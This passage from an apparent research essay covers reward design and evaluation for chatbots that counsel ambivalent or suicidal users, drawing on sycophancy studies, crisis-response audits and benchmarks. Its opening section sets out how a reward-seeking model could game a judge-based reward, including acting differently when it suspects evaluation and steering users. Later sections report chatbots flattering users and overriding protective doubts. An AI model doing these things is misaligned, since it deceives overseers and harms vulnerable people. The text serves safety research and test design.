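A developer could have the judge keep a list of the reasons a user gives on each side, then deduct points whenever a summary omits the strongest reason against the direction the model favours:

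reward = quality − 2 × omission

The reward is the average of DACT's three scores, minus 2 points if the summary omits the reason. The size of the deduction is arbitrary. A summary that averages 4.5 but omits the reason would fall to 2.5, below a complete summary that averages 4.

A model could satisfy this penalty with "I know you feel flat, but…" and spend the rest of the summary on the sister. It could also stop writing summaries, or steer the conversation so early that the user never mentions the flatness, leaving nothing to omit. The judge could require the summary to use the user's own words and check whether the model asked about both sides before summarising. The model could also ask the user whether the summary is right. A reward-seeking model might learn to do these things only when it suspects a judge is reading, so the developer would have to look for differences between its behaviour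 in tests and in ordinary use.

#### No reward for direction under equipoise

When a model should stay neutral, as with a decision about an abortion, it should earn nothing for moving the user either way:

reward = quality + g × direction

The switch g is 0 under equipoise, when the model should stay neutral, and 1 when it may take a side. The quality score here can't include cultivating change talk, because that measure rewards the model for encouraging users to argue for change. A measure of even-handedness would have to replace it.

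If the model sets the switch g itself and direction is worth up to 5 points, it earns more by deciding that steering is justified, so it may start to treat every break-up as dangerous. A separate system should therefore set g before the model replies, and the developer should rescale the rewards so that neither setting earns a higher reward. The model could still influence that system by asking the user questions that draw out alarming answers.

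Removing the reward also doesn't remove a bias the model learned elsewhere, which may be as hard to notice as Carl Rogers's own bias was for him. To find it, the developer could run pairs of conversations in which the user leans towards opposite options, and penalise any difference in how warmly or how often the model explores each option.

#### Credit for choices the person later endorses

Some weeks after the conversation, someone could ask the user whether the decision still feels like their own and whether they would make it again. The model would earn the same reward for a yes whether the user who wrote about lithium had stayed on the drug or stopped it with the psychiatrist's help. This measure comes closest to the purpose of the training, and unlike a thumbs-up, it gives the user time to see some of the consequences before answering.

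A user's later endorsement of a decision is still a form of approval, however, and persuasion can produce it. Sharma and colleagues found cases in which users had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement and acted on them. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. A model that remembers its users could also reassure them shortly before the follow-up. For some decisions, the answers would hardly vary. Nearly all the women in the American abortion study stood by their decision, so their answers couldn't show which conversations had helped.

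Missing answers to follow-up questions are the most serious problem. Someone who has died can't report regret, and someone in hospital after a relapse may not reply. If the developer counted only the answers it received, a model that harmed people could score better than one that kept them safe. Independent researchers would need to follow up at times the model can't predict, and find out what happened to the people who didn't answer. The reward would also have to count suicidal users' safety separately from what they say about the decision.

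Later endorsement may be more useful for checking a reward than as part of one, since a model has less opportunity to game a measure it never trains on. A developer could train with a rubric like DACT's and follow up with a random sample of consenting users. If users were no more likely to stand by their decisions after the highest-scoring conversations than after others, the developer would know to change the rubric before training on it further.

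## What current chatbots do to people's doubts

Few researchers have followed users for weeks to see whether they stand by their decisions. Most evidence on chatbots and decisions comes from experiments in which people make a small choice a few minutes after a conversation, or from tests that grade a chatbot's replies without measuring anyone's decision.

### Experiments on advice and decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a sycophantic chatbot did not push people further in the direction they already leaned. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or how to divide money between a savings account and a stock fund. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their final choice under one of three conditions, chosen at random: alone, after chatting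 for about three minutes with a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT, or after chatting with a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Among those who decided alone, the two sides' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Chatting with the ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. A more sycophantic version, in which 77% of the considerations were supportive, cancelled this effect and left the gap about the same as with no chat. Of 249 researchers who forecast the result, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

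Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped mainly by supplying information. People made smaller errors on questions with a right answer, and the gap narrowed more in tasks where the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing considerations. Users may also expect flattery and discount it, which would explain why people who often used AI moved more than people who seldom did. The number of questions the chatbot asked made no detectable difference. This is mildly discouraging for motivational interviewing, although questions about a lottery ticket are very different from questions about someone's sister.

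After chatting, participants were more confident that they had made the best decision, so the smaller gap doesn't show that they had more doubts. The conversation may have settled their doubts even as it moved them towards the middle from both sides. If the result carried over to lithium, a chat would make someone who leans towards stopping more inclined to stay on the drug, and someone who leans towards staying on it more inclined to stop. The second shift could be dangerous because lithium is protective, whereas sharing $1.50 instead of $2 harms nobody.

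Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two experiments with imagined conflicts, willingness was 28% and 21% lower with the sycophantic model. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a difference.

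An exploratory analysis in the same paper's 2025 preprint offers a possible reason. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. Another person is often the reason for a user's doubt, so a chatbot that leaves that person out doesn't have to argue against the doubt.

However, the experiments had no group without AI, so they can't show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or disagreement made them more willing. In the imagined conflicts, the comparison reply sided with a crowd that had judged the participant to be in the wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, instead compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, 2026). Among 1,099 people who each had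 a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic model did not lead to more blame of the other person or less perspective-taking than the neutral one. Some of the earlier effect may therefore have come from the disagreement.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the few longer studies. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or had no assigned AI. The sycophantic model did not leave people more certain of their views than the neutral one did, though it left them more certain than the challenging one did. It did make them more inclined to act on the chatbot's advice. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic model felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough. For someone thinking of stopping lithium, that feeling could be the main risk,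 because they still need to talk to their psychiatrist.

#### How true examples can create false certainty

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed how a chatbot can make people more confident in a mistaken belief without stating anything false. They gave 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it, and received another sequence from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might next see 8-10-12, which fits both the rule and the wrong guess.

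Suppose a participant thinks two rules are equally likely: "even numbers going up by two" and "any three even numbers". To use invented figures, suppose a random draw would produce 8-10-12 one time in ten under the first rule and one time in a hundred under the second. Seeing 8-10-12 in a random draw makes the first rule ten times as likely as the second, so the participant's confidence in the first rule should rise from 50% to 10/11, or 91%. Another example like it should raise it to 99%. But if the chatbot chose the examples because they fitted the participant's guess, it would have shown them whichever rule was true, so the participant's confidence should have stayed at 50%.

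When GPT-5.1 behaved as it ordinarily does, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. When the chatbot showed random sequences of even numbers instead, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points. The difference in discovery rates is large, but the size of the fall in confidence is uncertain because more people dropped out of the random version before giving a final rating.

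The lithium writer says they are fine now. A chatbot could respond by listing accurate signs of this: they have slept well, are working, and have had two quiet years. But someone who is well because of the drug would show the same signs as someone who no longer needs it. The list might make the writer much surer that they don't need lithium, even though it doesn't help show whether they do.

#### Why none of this settles what happens in a crisis

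The results conflict less than they seem, because the tasks differ. Conlon and Schwardmann compared having a chatbot with having none, in decisions where it could often add something useful. Cheng and Lee compared two kinds of chatbot reply about a quarrel, where the chatbot had only one side's account. In Batista and Griffiths's game, which they call abstract and low-stakes, all new evidence came through the chatbot. A personal crisis resembles the last two tasks more than the first, since the chatbot has little information beyond what the user tells it.

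None of the participants was deciding whether to live. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people discount a chatbot's flattery, but this requires keeping its bias in mind, which may be too much to expect of a suicidal person whose attention has narrowed to death. Averages can also hide rare, severe harm. If a chatbot badly harmed one user in a thousand, an experiment with 1,500 people would probably include only one or two such users, who would barely change the average.

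### People who are unsure, and people who keep asking

A chatbot's leaning probably matters most to people who find the decision hard. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan about two moral dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. After each participant answered, the experimenters had them read aloud a ChatGPT argument for the opposite view. About 32% reversed their judgement in one dilemma and 37% in the other.

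In both dilemmas, people who had found the judgement difficult were more likely to reverse it. Low confidence predicted reversal in only one dilemma, and trust in AI predicted it in neither. Since everyone read a counterargument, the study can't show how many people would have changed their minds if they had just been asked again. Reading the text aloud to an experimenter may also have added some pressure, and the study measured difficulty, which isn't quite ambivalence. Still, the arguments persuaded people in both directions, which is concerning if torn users are easier to persuade than others.

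People who are torn over a decision also tend to go back over the same event. Someone wondering whether to leave a partner may ask on four evenings what a silence at dinner meant. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to such repetition. Their test, MentalLoom, has 604 short accounts of ambiguous behaviour, such as a brother who asks a pointed question, folds his arms and then half-smiles. A scripted user asked each of eight models about the same event four times without adding new facts. Another model labelled how firmly each reply endorsed its explanations.

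| What the user asked | Merely possible | Likely or preferred | Near certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| List as many explanations as you can | 94% | 2% | 5% |
| I keep replaying it. What explains it? | 54% | 45% | 2% |
| I still feel unsettled. What explains it? | 74% | 25% | 2% |
| I need a clear answer. What explains it? | 61% | 34% | 5% |

These are averages across the eight models for users who mentioned no psychological problem, and some rows total more than 100% because of rounding. Fong and colleagues conclude that commitment can strengthen even when the evidence hasn't changed. The averages support this only weakly. Commitment rose most between the first two rows, where the request changed from a list to an opinion, then fell before rising again. Near-certain wording was as common at the end as at the start. In a fairer comparison, the models received the last request with and without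 the earlier turns, and their replies were more certain when the earlier turns were included.

DeepSeek-V3.1 fit the conclusion much more closely. Its near-certain explanations rose from 7% at the second request to 18% at the fourth, and from 8% to 25% when the user had described symptoms of depression. Across the models, later replies also interpreted the other person's feelings about the user more charitably. That may comfort someone who worries too much about a colleague, but it could weaken a protective doubt in someone who is half afraid of their partner. MentalLoom tested eight open models, several of them small, and involved no real users, so it doesn't show how often the leading chatbots do this.

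### Replies to people at risk of suicide

A person who mentions suicide to a chatbot may need the reply to offer a way to reach help and room to say what is holding them back. Studies of crisis replies have found chatbots failing at each.

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), 43 American therapists and trainees played five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Over seven turns, each client disclosed seven risk factors, including hopelessness, depression and an earlier suicide attempt. The participants worded each disclosure themselves and coded the model's reply before writing the next disclosure, which produced 829 coded replies.

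*An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, a summary by Sentio University, one of the institutions behind the study, reports that only 14% of the replies invited the client to keep talking. An invitation was about one-sixth as likely at the seventh disclosure as at the first. Nearly all the replies expressed empathy and nearly all encouraged the client to reach out to someone, but only 41% named a specific resource such as a crisis line. The model also acknowledged the risk more often as the conversation went on. A client could so receive a kind, accurate reply that gave them no opening to mention a daughter or a fear of dying.

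The study covers one model, released in April 2025, and the therapists were acting. Other models of that period did better. Sentio University's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, a comparison from July 2025, found that Claude was the most consistent at inviting people to continue. Such an invitation is one of the simplest ways a chatbot can support someone's doubt, and the difference between models suggests that developers can influence whether it offers one.

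In an October 2025 post, OpenAI reported that its model's replies had improved by the company's own definition of a good reply. Clinicians graded replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In the company's automated tests, the updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. The 52% figure is relative, so it doesn't show how often either model gave undesirable replies. Neither result distinguishes replies that discussed the person's own reasons for living from replies that only gave a helpline number.

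Outside evaluations also describe progress on the most blatant failures. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and similar requests when the user's distress should have been apparent. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that models likewise handled explicit risk better than less clear cases in 300 role plays that clinicians designed for the company Mpathic. Ambivalent people are often among the less clear cases. For example, someone who asks for help wording a goodbye letter may be hoping that the reader will ask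 about it.

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October 2026, describes new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, appears to describe the same research and identifies it as Scale AI's DistressBench. Voss reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the distress but gave no referral in about 35% of test conversations, which the headline misstates as 35% of chatbots. The failure was most pronounced in conversations of several turns, where the models tended to offer empathy instead of a referral.

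If developers correct only this failure, they might train a model to end every sad conversation with a phone number. Correcting only the failure that Judd and colleagues found might lead the model to keep people talking when they need a doctor. A chatbot can give the number and also ask what has kept the person going, all in the same reply. But a test that scores only one of these behaviors won't detect whether the model has stopped doing the other.

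### How people experience a refusal

Chatbots sometimes refuse to discuss the subject at all. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal.

One user described feeling shame, as though she had brought up something inappropriate. Another mentioned that alcohol now made him tired, and felt "infantilized" when the chatbot told him to see a doctor. One mental health professional in the study thought a hopeless person would probably take a refusal to mean "even the AI doesn't want to help me". A suicidal person who had just started to talk could take that as another reason to die.

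Users did not always prefer softer refusals, which change the subject politely. One preferred blunt refusals because she could at least recognise them. Users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing, and to blame its own limits rather than them. Several objected to standard referrals. One feared that calling a crisis line could bring the police to her door, a risk that a chatbot would seldom mention when recommending the line.

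Other evidence in the study favours referrals. A man who was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject later decided it "did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance". He lived ten minutes from a hospital, which he thought had made the advice easier to take. Survey participants also rated the long-term effects of refusals more favourably than the short-term effects (4.07 against 3.49 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful). Most were rating scenarios drawn from news stories and Reddit posts, where bad experiences are over-represented, and they were guessing at the long-term effects. Even so, a thumbs-down straight after a referral doesn't prove the referral was wrong.

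### Two people who voiced a doubt

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a health policy analyst. She confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and assumed job hunting was the cause. By Thanksgiving 2024 she had begun to talk about depression.

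Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, published some of the messages in a New York Times essay in August 2025. In one, Rottenberg told the chatbot that she planned to end her life but didn't want to, because of what it would do to her family. This was a plain statement of ambivalence. By Reiley's account, the chatbot urged her daughter to reach out to someone, which was standard advice and not callous. But the family she wanted to protect did not learn of the message in time. A chatbot might have asked which of them she could tell and offered to help her find the words, though nobody can know whether that would have saved her.

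The second case rests on allegations. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old in Texas who died by suicide in July 2025, sued OpenAI that November. According to their complaint, he brought up his brother's coming graduation, and ChatGPT replied that missing it would not be a failure, only a matter of timing. If the complaint quotes the exchange fairly, ChatGPT explained away a reason to stay alive, which is a clear example of overriding doubt. But the complaint presents only one side's case and selects from what may be a very long conversation. The parties dispute whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

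### Chatbots built for motivational interviewing

The chatbots in these studies and cases were general-purpose. Researchers have also built chatbots meant to work with ambivalence, and have tried at least two with real people.

MIBot is the stop-smoking chatbot from the University of Toronto whose conversations Ali analysed. In the trial with 106 smokers, participants rated their confidence that they could quit before talking to it and again a week later, and the average rose by 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The trial had no randomised comparison group, so the rise may be partly due to volunteering for a study about smoking or to thinking about the subject for a week. Low confidence is also only part of what holds smokers back, since someone can be sure they could quit and still not want to.

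Bak, Quan and colleagues tested CounselLLM, their diet counsellor for ambivalent people, more rigorously in one respect, because they compared it with a baseline chatbot. The stronger intentions people had afterwards were again self-reported, this time without a week's delay, and talking to a friendly counsellor may make anyone want to give an encouraging answer.

Neither trial shows that a chatbot changed what people smoked or ate. In both, it was also easy to decide which way the chatbot should steer people, since hardly anyone thinks a counsellor should stay neutral about cigarettes, and a clumsy question would have done participants little harm. To find out whether MIBot works even in this easier case, researchers could offer it to a random half of a group of smokers, offer the other half an equally friendly chatbot that doesn't evoke change talk, and test everyone's breath for carbon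 monoxide six months later.

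## Tests that tell overriding doubt from amplifying it

A test of a chatbot that talks to ambivalent people has to show how their doubt changed. Suppose the user who wrote about stopping lithium rates their reasons for stopping at 8 out of 10 and their reasons against at 7, talks to a chatbot, and then rates both again.

The chatbot may override the doubt, for instance by calling the last episode "ancient history", so that the 7 falls to 3. Overriding doubt is a fault when the act could cause serious, lasting harm, but it can be right when hesitating is dangerous, as when someone with chest pain is reluctant to call an ambulance.

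The chatbot may instead draw out doubt that was already there. The writer talks about the weeks their sister slept on the floor, and the rating rises from 7 to 9. Drawing out doubt this way is defensible in a decision about lithium, but it would be a fault in one that calls for equipoise, such as whether to end a pregnancy.

A chatbot can also create doubt where the user had none. Suppose another user has agreed with their psychiatrist to switch drugs and has no second thoughts until the chatbot suggests that the psychiatrist may have been in a hurry. The chatbot is at fault because that doubt is groundless. Raising doubt by telling the user a true and relevant fact they didn't know would be acceptable.

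Finally, both ratings may stay the same. Developers should want this result under equipoise, but it is a failure if the person needed a warning or crisis help.

Ratings of doubt rise whether the model draws out doubt the writer already had or creates new doubt, so testers also need the transcript to see who first mentioned each reason. A lower rating doesn't always mean the model overrode the doubt, since the writer may worry less for a good reason, such as learning that the psychiatrist can adjust the dose.

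### Tests of counselling skill

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, describe Evoke-Sim, a simulated smoker that is harder to win over than most simulated clients. They built 83 profiles from real smokers' conversations with MIBot, the Toronto stop-smoking chatbot. Each profile lists the smoker's background, motivations for quitting, barriers to it, and steps they might consider. A conversation has three stages:

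1. Within ten client turns, the counsellor has to draw out at least one motivation and one barrier.
2. The counsellor has to raise the client's "change score" to 3. The score is the number of change talk labels minus the number of sustain talk labels among the client's last ten.
3. The counsellor has to discuss possible next steps and get the client to commit to change.

At first the simulated client can draw only on the background. It reveals at most one new item per turn, and only if the counsellor asks about that kind of item. It refuses to discuss next steps before the third stage and ends the conversation if the counsellor keeps pressing for them. It also leaves if the change score falls to a set floor, which is between −3 and −6 depending on how ready the real smoker had felt.

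Zhu and colleagues tested three counsellors, all running on GPT-5.2. They told MINA to be persuasive and confrontational. MIBot used its usual instructions, and MI-Evoke added live information about the state of the simulation. For comparison, each counsellor also talked to an ordinary simulated client that could use its whole profile from the start. The table shows the share of conversations that ended in a commitment.

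| Counsellor | Ordinary simulated client | Evoke-Sim |
|---|---|---|
| MINA (confrontational) | 89% | 0% |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% |
| MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% |

The ordinary client nearly always committed to change, even after being badgered, so a test using such clients can hardly tell good counselling from bad. Evoke-Sim separates the three counsellors clearly, partly because its rules make it refuse or give sustain talk whenever a counsellor confronts or persuades. MINA's result of zero therefore doesn't show that confrontation fails with real smokers. MI-Evoke could also see some of the signals that controlled the client, which a real counsellor can't.

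With Evoke-Sim, MIBot drew out 90% of the clients' barriers but only 32% of their motivations. It still scored higher than MI-Evoke for empathy, complex reflections and reflections per question. Evoke-Sim therefore detects which side of the ambivalence the counsellor is bringing out, which these fidelity measures miss.

Evoke-Sim is worse at detecting overridden doubt. A client who makes six statements for quitting and three against gets the same change score, 3, as one who makes three for and none against because the counsellor changed the subject whenever a barrier came up. Simulated clients also invent facts. In an average conversation, 47% of Evoke-Sim's turns contained facts missing from the profile items available to it, compared with 7% for real smokers on a similar measure. Testers therefore can't reliably tell whether a reason belonged to the client or arose during the conversation.

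Jha and colleagues' benchmark of competence in motivational interviewing can't measure any effect on a client, because the models only added replies to existing dialogues. The researchers had written 96 of these dialogues and recorded the other 34 with patients in India.

On the recorded sessions, about 96% of the three best models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% for the psychiatrist who conducted the sessions. The models also made more than 2.8 reflections per question, compared with the psychiatrist's 1.2. Jha and colleagues warn that the scoring may have produced this lead, since it counts every complex reflection but gives no credit for "yeah", which is sometimes the most helpful reply. The psychiatrist's median turn was seven words, while the models' medians ranged from 27 to about 46.

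Short tests can also miss a chatbot that starts well and drifts. In *CALM-IT*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) generated 8,232 counselling dialogues of 30, 50 or 100 turns using four systems. Their own system, CALM-IT, keeps a running record of the client's mood, goals, readiness to change and rapport with the counsellor. Its scores for the conversation as a whole were about 1% lower on average at 100 turns than at 30. Without the record, the same system's scores fell by about 8%, and the scores of a rival system, KMI, fell by 7%. DeepSeek-V3 played both counsellor and client, and another model supplied many of the scores, so the drift may look different with real people.

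Nguyen and colleagues also measured what happened when the counsellor redirected the conversation. CALM-IT's clients accepted 64% of its redirections, the highest rate of the four systems, and sustain talk fell by about 8% on average after the strongest ones. The researchers count this fall as a success, but clients may also stop voicing an objection because the counsellor has steered away from it.

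### Tests of crisis safety

VERA-MH is an automated test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. To check it against human judgement, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had language models play ten fictional users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Clinicians and an LLM judge then rated whether the chatbot:

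- noticed possible risk
- asked about it directly
- guided the user to human help
- kept the conversation supportive
- respected the limits of an AI

After correction for chance, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The judge can therefore stand in for clinicians on most of these ratings, but it still misses some serious failures. When the clinicians rated the potential for harm as high, the judge did too 77% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge model.

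The simulated users were only partly convincing. Clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication at a median of 3 out of 5, and the users were as open about their thoughts as intended in only 37% of ratings. This weakens the test for ambivalent people, who may only hint at what they feel. The researchers and clinicians also work for the same mental health company, Spring Health, so an outside check would be useful.

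None of the five ratings covers the user's own reasons for living. Suppose a suicidal user mentions that their daughter has a school play on Friday. A chatbot could earn top marks without mentioning the daughter if it asks about safety, gives a crisis line, suggests calling a friend and reminds the user that it is an AI. A high MITI score also doesn't show that a chatbot discussed the person's own reasons.

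Two tests of user autonomy come closer. In one part of *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), users ask a model to make an important life decision for them and give reasons why it should, such as being stressed. This shows whether the model takes over the decision, but a model that declines can still favour one side through the questions it asks. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tests whether models supply context and trade-offs that let users judge for themselves, instead of telling them what to do. The average pass rate was only 47%. But a model could pass this part of ImpactBench while ignoring the reasons the user has already given.

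### Test sets compared with real conversations

Researchers write test prompts without knowing how often real users say such things. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, therefore compared four published test sets with a sample of 20,000 real conversations. They studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work.

One set includes ten prompts about suicide and self-harm. Ash gave a harmful reply to these 0.4% of the time, while three versions of GPT-5 did so 12% to 44% of the time. Two other sets had become too easy to be useful, because nearly every model passed.

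The remaining set measures how often a chatbot directly answers questions related to suicide. Ash did so 11% of the time and the GPT-5 models 54% to 68%. But a lower figure isn't always better. Ash directly answered only 5% of the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year.

An LLM judge flagged 800 of the real conversations as possibly involving suicide or self-injury. Psychologists read the roughly 340 that Ash's separate safety classifier had not flagged and found signs of risk in 80. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80. The other three, which involved self-injury but not suicide, make up 0.38% of the 800 flagged conversations and 0.015% of the whole sample.

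Stamatis and colleagues conclude that test sets may misestimate how a chatbot performs in real use. They are probably right, but we can't tell from their figures by how much. The harmful-reply test used only risky prompts, whereas most of the real conversations were not about suicide. The classifier also protected real users, but the researchers left it out when they ran the test sets. The 0.38% is a lower bound, because no psychologist read the conversations that the judge didn't flag.

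The audit turned up cases that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user had a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier missed it but Ash understood. In one of the three failures, Ash had helped a user through an urge to self-injure without giving a helpline number, and the user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone. Counting this as a failure may be right, since the next urge might not pass. But a count of crisis messages doesn't measure what helped the user that morning.

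### A proposal for a fuller test

The design below is a proposal. Researchers have tried some of its parts separately, but not the whole.

Its main component is the mirrored pair, two versions of a case with the same facts but with the user leaning in opposite directions. In one version, a user writing about lithium is thinking of stopping but keeps remembering their sister. In the other, the user plans to stay on lithium for their sister's sake but keeps thinking about how flat they feel. A judge records whether each reply supports the protective side.

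ELEPHANT, a test of sycophancy, uses a related method. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) explains that the test gives a model the same conflict from each person's side. If the model tells both people that they are not in the wrong, its judgements are inconsistent and count as sycophantic.

Suppose a model supports the protective side in 90 of 100 cases when the user leans that way, but in only 40 of 100 when the user leans the other way. Its support differs by 50 points depending on the user's leaning. If the cases are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about plus or minus 11 points, so the gap is far too large to be chance. The model would have scored 90% on a test with only the first kind of user. On a test that pooled both groups, it would have scored 65%, the same as a model that supported the protective side in 65 of 100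 cases with each group.

A model that supports the protective side in 40 cases out of 100 with both kinds of user has no gap, so a small gap isn't enough. A gap of zero may not be ideal either, because someone who already leans towards staying on lithium needs less help finding reasons to. A model might sensibly support that side more often when the user leans away from it.

A third version with no leaning would show where the gap comes from. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked models which of two groups of people to save, first without a hint, then with matching hints in favour of each group. A hint shifted the choices by 15 points on average. In 44% of the cases where a model had seemed neutral without a hint, it yielded more easily in one direction than the other.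 Some hints shifted choices away from the group they favoured. In the lithium example, if the model supported the protective side in 85 of 100 neutral cases, nearly all of the 50-point gap would come from giving way to users who want to stop.

Each pair should continue for several turns. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave two models relationship questions in which the user was either unsure or assumed they were right, and the difference between the replies grew after a follow-up question. Its LLM judges often disagreed with human raters about whether a reply had accepted the user's framing, so clinicians would need to check a sample of the judge's decisions. The judge must also distinguish acknowledging a concern from endorsing a claim, as *FIGS* (2026) does for sycophancy. For example, "You're tired of feeling flat" acknowledges the flatness without supporting the plan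 to stop.

Equipoise items, which could include whether to end a pregnancy, donate a kidney or join a clinical trial, have no protective side, so the model should not steer in any of them. If it steers in 30 of 100, testers should report that figure alongside the 50-point gap, because the two measure separate faults. Averaging them would hide the difference between a model that gives way to users and one that steers everybody towards caution. Equipoise items also need mirrored versions. If all 30 replies favoured continuing a pregnancy, that would suggest a bias in the model, while replies that favoured whatever the user was leaning towards would suggest sycophancy.

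A model that asks everyone "What's holding you back?" would look good if it were tested only with ambivalent users. The test also needs users who have made a decision and express no doubt, such as someone who has planned a move for a year and wants help packing. The judge would count how often the model raises a doubt without giving a relevant fact to support it.

The last part checks summaries for omitted reasons, as the proposed training penalty does. This is easier in a test than in training, because test writers have a full list of the reasons a scripted user gives. Testers should repeat the check late in a long conversation. They can also use the list to tell whether a new reason came from the user or the model, as long as the simulated user can't invent reasons.

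### What only studies with people can show

A judge can record that a reply supported one side, but to learn whether a person's doubt grew, researchers would have to ask that person to rate both sides before and after the conversation. Rating the sides beforehand might itself affect the decision, as a decisional balance can, so some participants should give ratings only afterwards.

Asking people what they thought of the chatbot can't replace these tests. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral certain acts were. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to shift their ratings. The ratings moved in the intended direction, and the change persisted two weeks later among the 47 who returned. Yet participants found this chatbot about as likeable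 and convincing as one that discussed something else with them.

A study of ambivalence should improve on that design by choosing at random whether the chatbot pushes each rating up or down. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer twice. The researchers report checks that ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have avoided the problem.

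Researchers need a longer follow-up to measure behaviour. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial with 2,302 people, in which 75% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about this after two weeks, and the figure was 60% for severe personal issues and high-stakes recommendations. Some of these people might have done the same without the advice. With permission, researchers could also check lithium users' prescriptions and appointments, and ask them some weeks later whether the decision still felt like their own.

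Suicide attempts are too rare for most studies to use as the main outcome. Among the Canadian emergency patients in the study by Naherniak and colleagues, about 2.8% returned after an attempt within six months. At that rate, a trial with 500 such patients in each group would have about 14 attempts per group. If a better chatbot prevented a quarter of them, its group would have 10 or 11, and chance could easily produce that difference. Researchers could more easily measure whether people made an appointment or used their safety plan.

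### Running such studies with people at risk

One reason Zhu and colleagues give for using simulated clients is that exposing real clients to unqualified chatbot counsellors raises ethical problems. But people at risk already talk to chatbots, and if research leaves them out, they use systems nobody has tested with people like them.

Researchers could begin with less risky decisions, such as those about smoking or changing jobs, then recruit people who are stable on a medicine and whose doctor knows about the study, and include suicidal people only if the earlier results are reassuring. They should not assign anyone to a chatbot they expect to override a protective doubt. With suicidal participants, both versions of the chatbot should offer crisis help, and they could differ only in whether they also ask what has kept the person going. A clinician would need to be on call, and an independent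 board should be able to stop the trial under rules set in advance.

A small pilot can reveal unexpected harms. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who discussed relationships with a Google DeepMind chatbot on five consecutive days. In a pilot with 119 people, they noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they rewrote its instructions before the main study. Afterwards, they told participants which version they had used and why, and let them have their data removed.

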